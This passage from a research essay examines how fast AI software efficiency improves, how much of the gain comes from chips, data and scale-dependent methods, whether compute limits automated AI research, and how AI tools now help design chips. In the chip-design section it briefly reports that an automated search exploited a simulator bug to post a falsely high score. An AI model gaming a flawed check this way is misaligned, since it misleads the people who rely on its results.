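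This comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute, because Meta trained Llama 2 with far less compute than the largest models of 2023. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's estimate. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier training runs grows 5× a year, which would be only about 13-fold growth in the 19 months between the two models. Under the same equation, 13-fold growth would raise the log-odds by 0.88, not much more than the 0.69 from shared progress.

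Software matters most for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and shared progress and advantages specific to individual companies contributed about equally. If smaller developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

### The range of current estimates

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He compared that study with three from 2025: one by Scher, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by his own team. All four mainly measure pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. His best guess also covers post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

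| Estimate | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Scher (2025) | 16× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Ho's and Scher's are 80% intervals, the 2024 study's is a 90% interval, and the other two are 95% intervals. Scher's range also surrounds an overall guess of 20×, not the median of 16×. Ho warns that his numbers might change from one day to the next.

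A comparison of two models gives a similar order of magnitude. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro. Ho derives a gain of 2–5× a year from that gap. He concludes that severalfold progress each year is likely, but that the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

### Thin data and hidden differences

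The ranges are wide partly because few models have all the necessary data. A trend at a fixed score may rest on a handful of models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year.

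Developers of the largest models often don't disclose how much compute they used. Mertens and colleagues relied on one outside source for the compute figures of 16 models, including some of the most important. When they left these models out, compute was still the main driver of frontier performance, though the remaining data provided less evidence about the largest proprietary models.

Benchmarks also make these estimates less reliable, because developers can train a model to do well on a particular test without improving it as much at other work. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap in efficiency within companies was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Anson Ho thinks such targeting inflates the estimates only slightly, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

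The lack of data on post-training probably has the opposite effect, causing estimates to understate recent progress. The 2024 study excluded post-training, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as about 10 times more compute would have. He allowed for such gains in his best guess, but there is too little public data on post-training compute to measure a trend.

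Compute and software improved at the same time, so even with good data it would be hard to tell how much models improved because they were newer and how much because they were larger. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation, and versions in which the exponents change over time fitted almost as well as the one they chose. Their method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, which *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) credits with much of the gain.

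Estimates can also be biased because developers choose how much compute and data to use, and the quality of their software may influence that choice. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the bias can go in either direction. For example, if the developers with the best software also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The equation contains no measure of a developer's software advantage, so the fit attributes that advantage to data. The estimate of the exponent q is then too high, and the estimated rate of software progress, which depends on b/q, is too low.

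The method instead overestimates software progress if developers with better software use less data because they can lead the market without more data. In Whitfill's simulations, the true growth rate of software efficiency was 45% a year. The method's estimate was 16.5% when developers with better software tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much Whitfill assumed software varies between developers.

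Whitfill thinks the direction of the bias is hard to know, but he offers one piece of evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where every model uses the same software, the exponent q is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If bias caused the whole difference, progress would be about nine times slower than estimated, and compute requirements would halve every 6 years instead of every 8 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, but in his 2026 review, Anson Ho accepts that the criticism could be devastating for his estimate.

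The company effects in the "secret sauce" study remove part of this bias because they account for any lasting advantage a developer has. They can't correct for differences between models from the same company, which are also large.

### How much of the compute growth came from better chips

Most of these studies don't split the growth of physical compute between spending and better chips, although only better chips are directly relevant to AI-assisted chip design.

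Hernandez and Brown made an early attempt to separate the contributions of hardware and software. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They assumed that hardware improved at the original rate of Moore's law, or roughly 8-fold over six years, and attributed the rest of the growth to spending and to running more chips in parallel. On this assumption, better hardware accounts for about 16% of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

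In more recent data, better chips account for a somewhat larger share of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5× a year, while chip price-performance has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. These estimates are roughly consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. Better chips therefore account for ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5, or about 25%, of the growth in compute, with a range of 19% to 31% based on the confidence interval for price-performance.

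In a separate analysis of training runs since 2018, Epoch AI found that chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of training runs 1.53×. Faster chips account for about 27% of the resulting growth in training compute. This measure ignores price, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as a hardware improvement even if it also costs twice as much.

Estimates of compute growth also include the effects of some software work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers must keep improving their code to hold utilisation steady as chips get faster and training runs spread over more of them. An outsider sees a larger training run at the same utilisation, and so attributes the whole gain to compute growth.

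Better chips account for an even smaller share of the growth in effective compute when software is included. The table divides that growth among better chips, spending and software for different rates of software progress, using compute growth of 5× a year and price-performance growth of 1.49× a year. Longer training runs count as spending because they use more chip time.

| Software progress per year | Share from software | Share from spending | Share from better chips |
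|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| 3× | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| 10× | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| 50× | 71% | 22% | 7% |

Better chips therefore account for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the growth in effective compute at most plausible rates of software progress. If chip price-performance grew 2.2× a year instead of the current 1.49×, its logarithmic growth rate would double. The logarithmic growth rate of effective compute would rise by only 10% with software progress of 10× a year, and by 15% with software progress of 3×.

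These shares reflect a period when spending rose very quickly, and developers can't more than triple their budgets every year indefinitely. If spending stopped growing, better chips would provide all the growth in physical compute. Their share of the growth in effective compute would rise from 10% to 15% if software improves 10× a year, and from 15% to 27% if it improves 3× a year.

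## Experiments and company data on whether software progress needs more hardware

The estimate that better chips account for only a small share of progress rests on the assumption that software improves at the same pace however much hardware developers have. There are two reasons to doubt this. Some new methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer that never bought more chips would miss most of their benefit. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If software progress depends heavily on hardware, better chips matter more than their historical share suggests, and AI systems that improved only software would soon run short of computing power.

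### Small gains from most changes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold software gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In their first experiments, called ablations, they swapped one component of a Transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards.

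| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser in place of plain gradient descent | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary in place of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model where each word stands in the text | 1.44 |
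| SwiGLU in place of GeLU activation | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm in place of layer normalisation | Normalises with a simpler calculation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the training steps over time | Below 1.05 |

Together, the changes achieve less than the product of their individual gains. For four changes to the Transformer since 2017, that product is 3.55-fold, but the combined gain was only 1.33-fold. The same overlap limited the total gain, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, to 7.9-fold instead of 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Measuring gains by replacing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each new component contributed.

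They then added estimates from other research for three improvements that are hard to test in small models: better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They fitted the best results to the equation

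L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and α is its steepness. They found an α of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components barely changed the slope, but the Transformer's line is much steeper than the LSTM's.

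An example shows why the slope matters. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The reducible loss (the part that compute can remove) halves with every 10,000-fold increase in compute under the old method, and with every 1,000-fold increase under the new one.

| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
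|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1/2 | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 10²¹ | 1/4 | 10²³ | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | 1/8 | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

A developer adopts the new method at 10¹⁸ FLOP and makes no further software improvements, but it buys enough chips to make its training runs four times larger every year. After five years, its runs use about 10²¹ FLOP, and the new method's gain over the old one has risen from 10-fold to 100-fold, or about 59% a year. An analyst who used the old method as the reference would credit software with a quarter of the growth in effective compute, although the developer had only added hardware. With the new method as the reference, the analyst would find no software progress.

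In general, the gain grows in proportion to C^(α₂/α₁ − 1), where α₁ is the old method's slope and α₂ is the new one's. With the measured slopes, the exponent is 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues describe a real case similar to the example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers whose gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

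Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and the data set only 1.9 times larger. In 2022 researchers at Google's DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow about equally. The gain from switching to the newer rule increases as training runs get very large. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published Chinchilla equation, without training models to test it, and assumed that developers had followed both rules.

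Extrapolated to the compute of a notable 2023 model, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains are as follows.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. More chips alone didn't produce that 88%, because researchers had to invent the Transformer, which already beat the LSTM in small runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same list of innovations yields a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. The remaining factor of about 170, or 63% of the total on a logarithmic scale, appears only in larger runs.

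Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in effective compute if software progress depends on growing compute. With software progress of 3× a year, their share is about 15%, but it would be about 21% if 63% of that progress did.

The scale-dependent share could be even higher, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain rises with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

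### Improvements that also help small models

Developers with little compute can still benefit from some new methods. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large scales. They class the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent. Based on the original publications, they estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, and less than 2-fold for each compute-independent advance.

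They also trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of the changes they tested alter attention to save memory or computation. Multi-query attention stores less information about earlier words, and sparse attention relates each word to only some of them.

| Change | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
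|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving even if the supply of computing power froze. Their experiments only partly support this. The combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain kept shrinking as models grew, these changes would help little in the largest training runs, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

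The results for the compute-dependent changes are also weak evidence. Both changes made the smaller model less efficient and barely changed the efficiency of the larger one, so neither test found the large benefit that the theory predicts at scale. The larger model's figures are doubtful as well, because both changes reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition.

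FlashAttention's gain of about 1 leaves out its main benefit, because the gain is measured in operations and a faster kernel saves time instead. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which would also help a developer with a fixed stock of chips.

### Extrapolating from small experiments

The largest training runs by Gundlach and colleagues used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their estimate for 2023 extrapolates the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, points out that scale dependence might change with scale, in which case the lines may not stay straight. The effect of a small error in their slopes also grows the further the lines are extended.

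To test how much such errors matter, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's slopes by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain in every variant, which makes that conclusion much firmer than the 3,360-fold estimate.

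The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might have a steeper line, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each design, and they found that a two-layer LSTM did no better than their single-layer version.

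Their reconstruction stops in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. Forethought thinks the gain from this training probably depends on scale too. The training rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, so a model too weak to solve any of them has nothing to learn from. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

### Better data as a rival explanation

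Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments can't show how much of the historical gain came from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that data was the main source in recent years. It compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their designs and training methods are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better because its developers trained it on text much closer to the tasks people test. This argument rests on experience in the field, not on measurements. The essay proposes settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute each time.

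In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains.

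These gains overlap too. The newest recipe with the newest data was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data (1.57-fold a year for six years), while multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement.

This result can be consistent with the 88% share for two scale-dependent changes, because the two studies measured different things. Every recipe in the 2026 experiment was a Transformer, and Patel and Han found the best balance of model size and data for each one. Their experiment therefore didn't measure gains from switching from LSTMs to Transformers or from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. Scale-dependent changes could have produced most of the gain between 2012 and 2023, and data could have produced most of the gain Transformer developers have made since 2019.

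Better data may also help large models less. A small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose carefully what it learns, whereas a large one can absorb more mediocre text and needs more text than a strictly filtered collection contains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In another study, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the older web data sets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, though the study's own new data set was said to give a 10-fold gain. A 12-fold gain from better web text is therefore probably too high an estimate for the largest models.

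However, Patel and Han did not test AI-written text, expert-written examples or the practice tasks that developers now buy in large quantities. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho concludes that both data and scale dependence matter. Ho notes that capabilities improved in 2025 although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

If data drives software progress, developers can make more progress without increasingly large training runs. They still need chips, because they compare data sets by training test models on them, and they use AI systems to write new training text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could do much of this testing, so progress on data might speed up once AI does the research. But most of the data sets in the experiment are selections from the same collection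 of web pages, and the gains from better selection are limited. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow AI-driven acceleration without stopping it.

### Researchers and chips as inputs

Even a method that works at any scale takes experiments to find. The question is whether a company with many more researchers, human or artificial, could make software improve much faster with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe software research with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output:

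rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the software, K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated work when many researchers work at once. F combines compute and labour into a single measure of research effort:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

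Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either one limits progress. When σ is zero, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a delivery firm needs one driver per van.

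The table shows what happens if research labour grows 100-fold while experiment compute stays the same. Compute and labour have equal weight (γ = 0.5), and both start at 1. The last column shows how much a company would then gain by doubling its experiment compute.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Further gain from twice the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
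| 2.58 | 35 times | 5% |
| 1 | 10 times | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 98% |
| 0 | No change | 100% |

If researchers and computing power for experiments are strong substitutes, automated researchers would greatly speed up software progress on existing chips, and more chips for experiments would add little. If the two are strong complements, the new researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish.

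### What AI companies' choices reveal

The price of computing has fallen steeply while researchers' wages have not, so past choices between the two offer a way to estimate σ. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, DeepSeek and the American developer Anthropic for various years from 2014 to 2024. They then fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where H is the number of employees, w their wage and r the rental price of compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that companies increased compute per employee much more than in proportion to the fall in its relative price. By this measure, compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

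That version assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research whatever the size of the leading models. But if researchers must test ideas in models close to the frontier, experiments get bigger as the frontier advances. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K in the production function with the number of frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

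The factor x accounts for experiments run below frontier scale. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment at one-thousandth of frontier scale as from a full-scale one, x is 1,000. With this change, the fitted equation gains a term for training compute, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and frontier experiments perfect complements.

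The two versions disagree because prices fall in one and rise in the other. If a unit of compute becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest training run grows 100-fold, an experiment at frontier scale costs 10 times as much. Companies bought far more compute per researcher as computing got cheaper, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. They also kept paying for frontier experiments as those got more expensive, which suggests their researchers couldn't do without them.

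Random error can't explain the gap. The standard errors, which allow for mistakes in the data, are 0.66 and 0.42, so the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data and assumptions.

| Data or method | σ for compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
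| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. That holds for the frontier-experiment estimates, which are all near or below zero. The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is less secure, because a different calculation of compute prices puts σ slightly below 1, which would make them weak complements.

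Both versions also rest on poor data. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts included staff outside research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Their research compute figures are the weakest. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year.

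This assumption weakens the frontier-experiment version most. Setting research compute at a third of training compute makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the data contain no information about how many the companies actually ran. The fitted equation also explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but part of that fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides.

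Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The simpler one is based on better data, but adding training compute to the equation drastically changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if the simpler version were correct. Their results are compatible with anything from a severe shortage of experiments to almost no shortage.

### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Automated researchers might need less compute for each discovery than people do. They could learn to draw reliable conclusions from smaller tests, which would raise x and give a company more useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that x stays constant, so their estimate doesn't account for this. More careful researchers could also predict which experiments will fail, design each one to answer several questions, and stop unpromising runs early.

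Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If new methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. This benefit disappears under the frontier-experiment version's assumption that test models must grow along with the largest training run. A company could keep the benefit by holding its largest model at the same size for a while.

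Past data may also be a poor guide to workers of a new kind. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality. In the years they studied, companies could hire more people, but not people who thought 100 times faster, so the companies' choices don't show how far faster thinking can replace experiments.

The main obstacle to running experiments that use less compute is that results can change with scale. A researcher who tested sparse attention only in the 50-million-parameter model of Sanderson and colleagues would have rejected it, since it doubled the compute needed. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

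Researchers can partly solve this problem by testing an idea at several small sizes and measuring the slope. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope this way, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017. Such tests can show that an idea deserves a larger trial, but they can't replace that trial, because a modest error in the slope changed the predicted total gain from hundreds to tens of thousands.

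### The value of extra chips when AI does the research

Once AI systems do the research, chips provide labour as well as compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu model this by adding the number of AI researchers that a company's inference chips can run to the human workforce. If AI does nearly all the work, doubling the chips available for research doubles both the AI researchers and the experiment compute. Research effort in their production function then doubles whatever the value of σ, although duplicated work may reduce the effect on progress.

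The elasticity matters more for how much software improvements can increase research effort without new chips. Suppose research needs AI labour and experiments in fixed proportions (σ = 0), and a company divides its chips equally between them. If better software then lets AI researchers run on a tenth as many chips, the company can move most of its chips to experiments, but research effort rises only 1.8-fold. Even if AI researchers needed no chips, research effort could only double, and any further increase would require more chips or experiments that use fewer of them. With σ at 2.58, the company could put most of its chips into running AI researchers, and research effort would keep growing as each researcher needed fewer chips.

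If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the value of new chips also depends on how the company uses them. A company that doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest training run can run no more of these experiments than before. It gets a more capable model, but its research speeds up only if that model is better at research. To run more experiments at this scale, it has to increase its research compute faster than the size of its largest training run.

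Larger training runs can still help research by revealing which methods work at scale. Forethought argues that if a new method's advantage grows with compute, larger runs make the improvement easier to notice, because the advantage eventually exceeds anything that careful tuning of the old method could achieve. New chips could therefore make useful ideas easier to find, as well as allowing more tests.

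The implications for progress on a fixed stock of chips are less clear. Part of the past software gain came from growing compute, so extrapolating the whole historical rate to a period without new chips will overestimate progress. But Forethought also points out that different methods may be useful at each level of compute. Researchers have had little time to explore what works at today's largest scales, and automated researchers might find more there than the record from smaller models suggests.

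## Tests of AI systems that design chips

Engineers now use AI systems in most stages of chip design, from architecture and RTL code to physical layout. They verify that the RTL code meets the specification, and before sending the design to be manufactured, they run final checks, called sign-off, on the layout's timing, power and manufacturability. At most stages an AI system proposes a design and conventional software tests it, so AI can improve a design only as fast and as reliably as that software can test it.

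### Architecture

Language models can invent small parts of a processor's architecture. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a better cache replacement policy. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, building on the versions that score best. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor may soon need again. When it is full, the replacement policy determines what to discard, and a bad choice makes the processor wait for slower main memory.

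ArchAgent writes each policy as code for ChampSim, a processor simulator, and measures how many instructions the simulated processor completes per clock cycle. The table compares its policies with the best earlier ones. All gains are relative to a simple rule that discards whatever the processor used least recently.

| Test programs | Search time | Gain from best earlier policy | Gain from ArchAgent's policy |
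|---|---|---|---|
| Google data-centre programs, four cores | 2 days | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| SPEC 2006, a standard benchmark, one core | 18 days | 7.0% | 8.0% |

ArchAgent beat the previous best cache policy by 5.3% after two days on Google's programs, but by only 0.9% after 18 days on SPEC 2006. Researchers had competed on SPEC 2006 for years, and their policies already reached about 90% of the best possible rate of finding data in the cache. Google's programs were largely unstudied, and they ran 9.5% slower with Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on SPEC 2006, than with a simple rule.

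This contrast suggests that AI's gains depend heavily on how much work people have already done. AI may quickly find easy improvements in neglected areas, which would be a one-off gain, but it faces the same diminishing returns as human researchers in well-studied ones. The two tests used different programs and processors, so they can't provide a value for β.

Even small gains could speed up progress if AI finds them sooner. Human researchers had usually improved on the previous best policy by 1–3%, and the gains were shrinking. Gupta and colleagues asked the creators of earlier policies how long the work had taken, and concluded that ArchAgent achieved its SPEC 2006 gain three to five times faster. People still had to check afterwards that engineers could build the policy in hardware, and to work out why it performed better.

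ArchAgent can also tune a policy after the chip has left the factory. Its SPEC 2006 policy has 13 settings that don't affect how much storage it needs, and adjusting them separately for each program raised the gain over the previous best to about 2.4%. A chip that exposed such settings could improve while in use, unlike most hardware. But the researchers tuned and tested the settings on the same recorded programs, so other programs might benefit less.

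*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied a second version of the system to a harder problem: designing prefetchers, which predict what data a program will need and fetch it early. The design had to cover three levels of cache at once, and a change that helped at one level could cancel the gains at another. The system therefore improved one level at a time before optimising all three together. Within two months it beat the winner of a 2026 prefetching championship by 0.3% under the same rules. Its lead was larger on a single-core processor with limited memory bandwidth, where it gained 4.6% over the competition's baseline, compared with 2.6% for the human-designed winner.

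Slow simulation limited both projects. A single test on one simulated core can take more than 12 hours, and some tests on several cores take two to four days. The researchers used shorter simulations during the search and longer ones to confirm the results. In the second project they simulated several cores only in the final stage, which Gonzalez and colleagues believe is why the multi-core gains were small.

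Automated search also exploits errors in the simulator. One early ArchAgent policy appeared to beat the previous best by 3–4% because some data that the processor should have written to memory disappeared. A real chip with this policy would have lost data. ChampSim contained a check against this, but the researchers had compiled it in a faster mode that removed the check.

These experiments used simulated general-purpose processors, and their percentages don't apply to AI chips, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices. But the experiments show that AI can devise new mechanisms as well as adjust existing ones.

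### Writing and verifying the logic

RTL suits language models because both RTL and the tests engineers write for it are code. When a test fails, an AI agent can trace the cause and change the code. Established simulators, along with formal verification tools that check a design's logic mathematically, then determine whether the new version works.

Companies that sell chip design software report large gains from AI agents. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the market, and Empyrean is the largest Chinese supplier. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collects their claims and notes that every figure comes from a vendor or one of its customers.

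| Company | Claimed gain | Work measured | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | More than 40 times faster | One RTL validation loop | A typical five-week loop |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times faster | Time to validated RTL | Its own software without agents |
| Synopsys | 2 times faster, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified RTL | A team working four to six months |
| Fujitsu, using Synopsys's agents | 10–30% more productive | Writing RTL | Human experts' work |
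| Siemens | More than 10 times faster | Measuring the properties of standard circuits | Not stated |
| Empyrean | One week instead of four | One circuit layout task | The task's previous duration |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the companies measured different tasks against different baselines. An "up to" figure also describes the best case, not a typical project. Comparing Synopsys's claims with each other is more informative. Synopsys says its agents speed up one part of the work by as much as 50 times, but they usually speed up the whole path from specification to verified RTL by only two times.

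Customers have published little evidence of how well Synopsys's chip-design agents work. Synopsys named AMD as an evaluator in July, and AMD has endorsed the agents without releasing an analysis. Intel, MediaTek and Samsung also praised them without giving results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Synopsys plans to make the agents generally available by the end of 2026. DSO.ai, its older tool for optimising existing designs, has contributed to more than 100 production tape-outs.

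AI can make narrow chip-design tasks much faster. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that adapting a library of small standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers ten months, and that AI cut this to one night. He added that Nvidia was still "a long way" from having AI design a whole graphics processor.

AI also saves time on routine work. Chip design researcher Igor Markov told Tom's Hardware (*AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*) that engineers used to spend a couple of days turning written descriptions of a chip's power network into a form that design tools can use. With AI, this takes a couple of hours, plus time to check the result. Markov expects larger savings from agents that manage the whole design flow, for example by stopping a run that cannot succeed.

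The start-up Architect Labs went furthest in handing logic design to AI. Two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI chip, and the company says its AI then generated and verified the RTL and produced the firmware, the chip's built-in control software. The work took less than two weeks, and the design runs models with more than a billion parameters.

Redwood has never been taped out, however. Architect Labs runs it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This can show that the logic works, but not how fast a dedicated chip would run or how much power it would draw. The company claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, but as Tom's Hardware points out, that figure is a projection for a chip that Samsung would manufacture. Redwood's two weeks also can't be compared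 with the nine months OpenAI reports for taking Jalapeño to tape-out, because a tape-out also requires a finished physical layout.

### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

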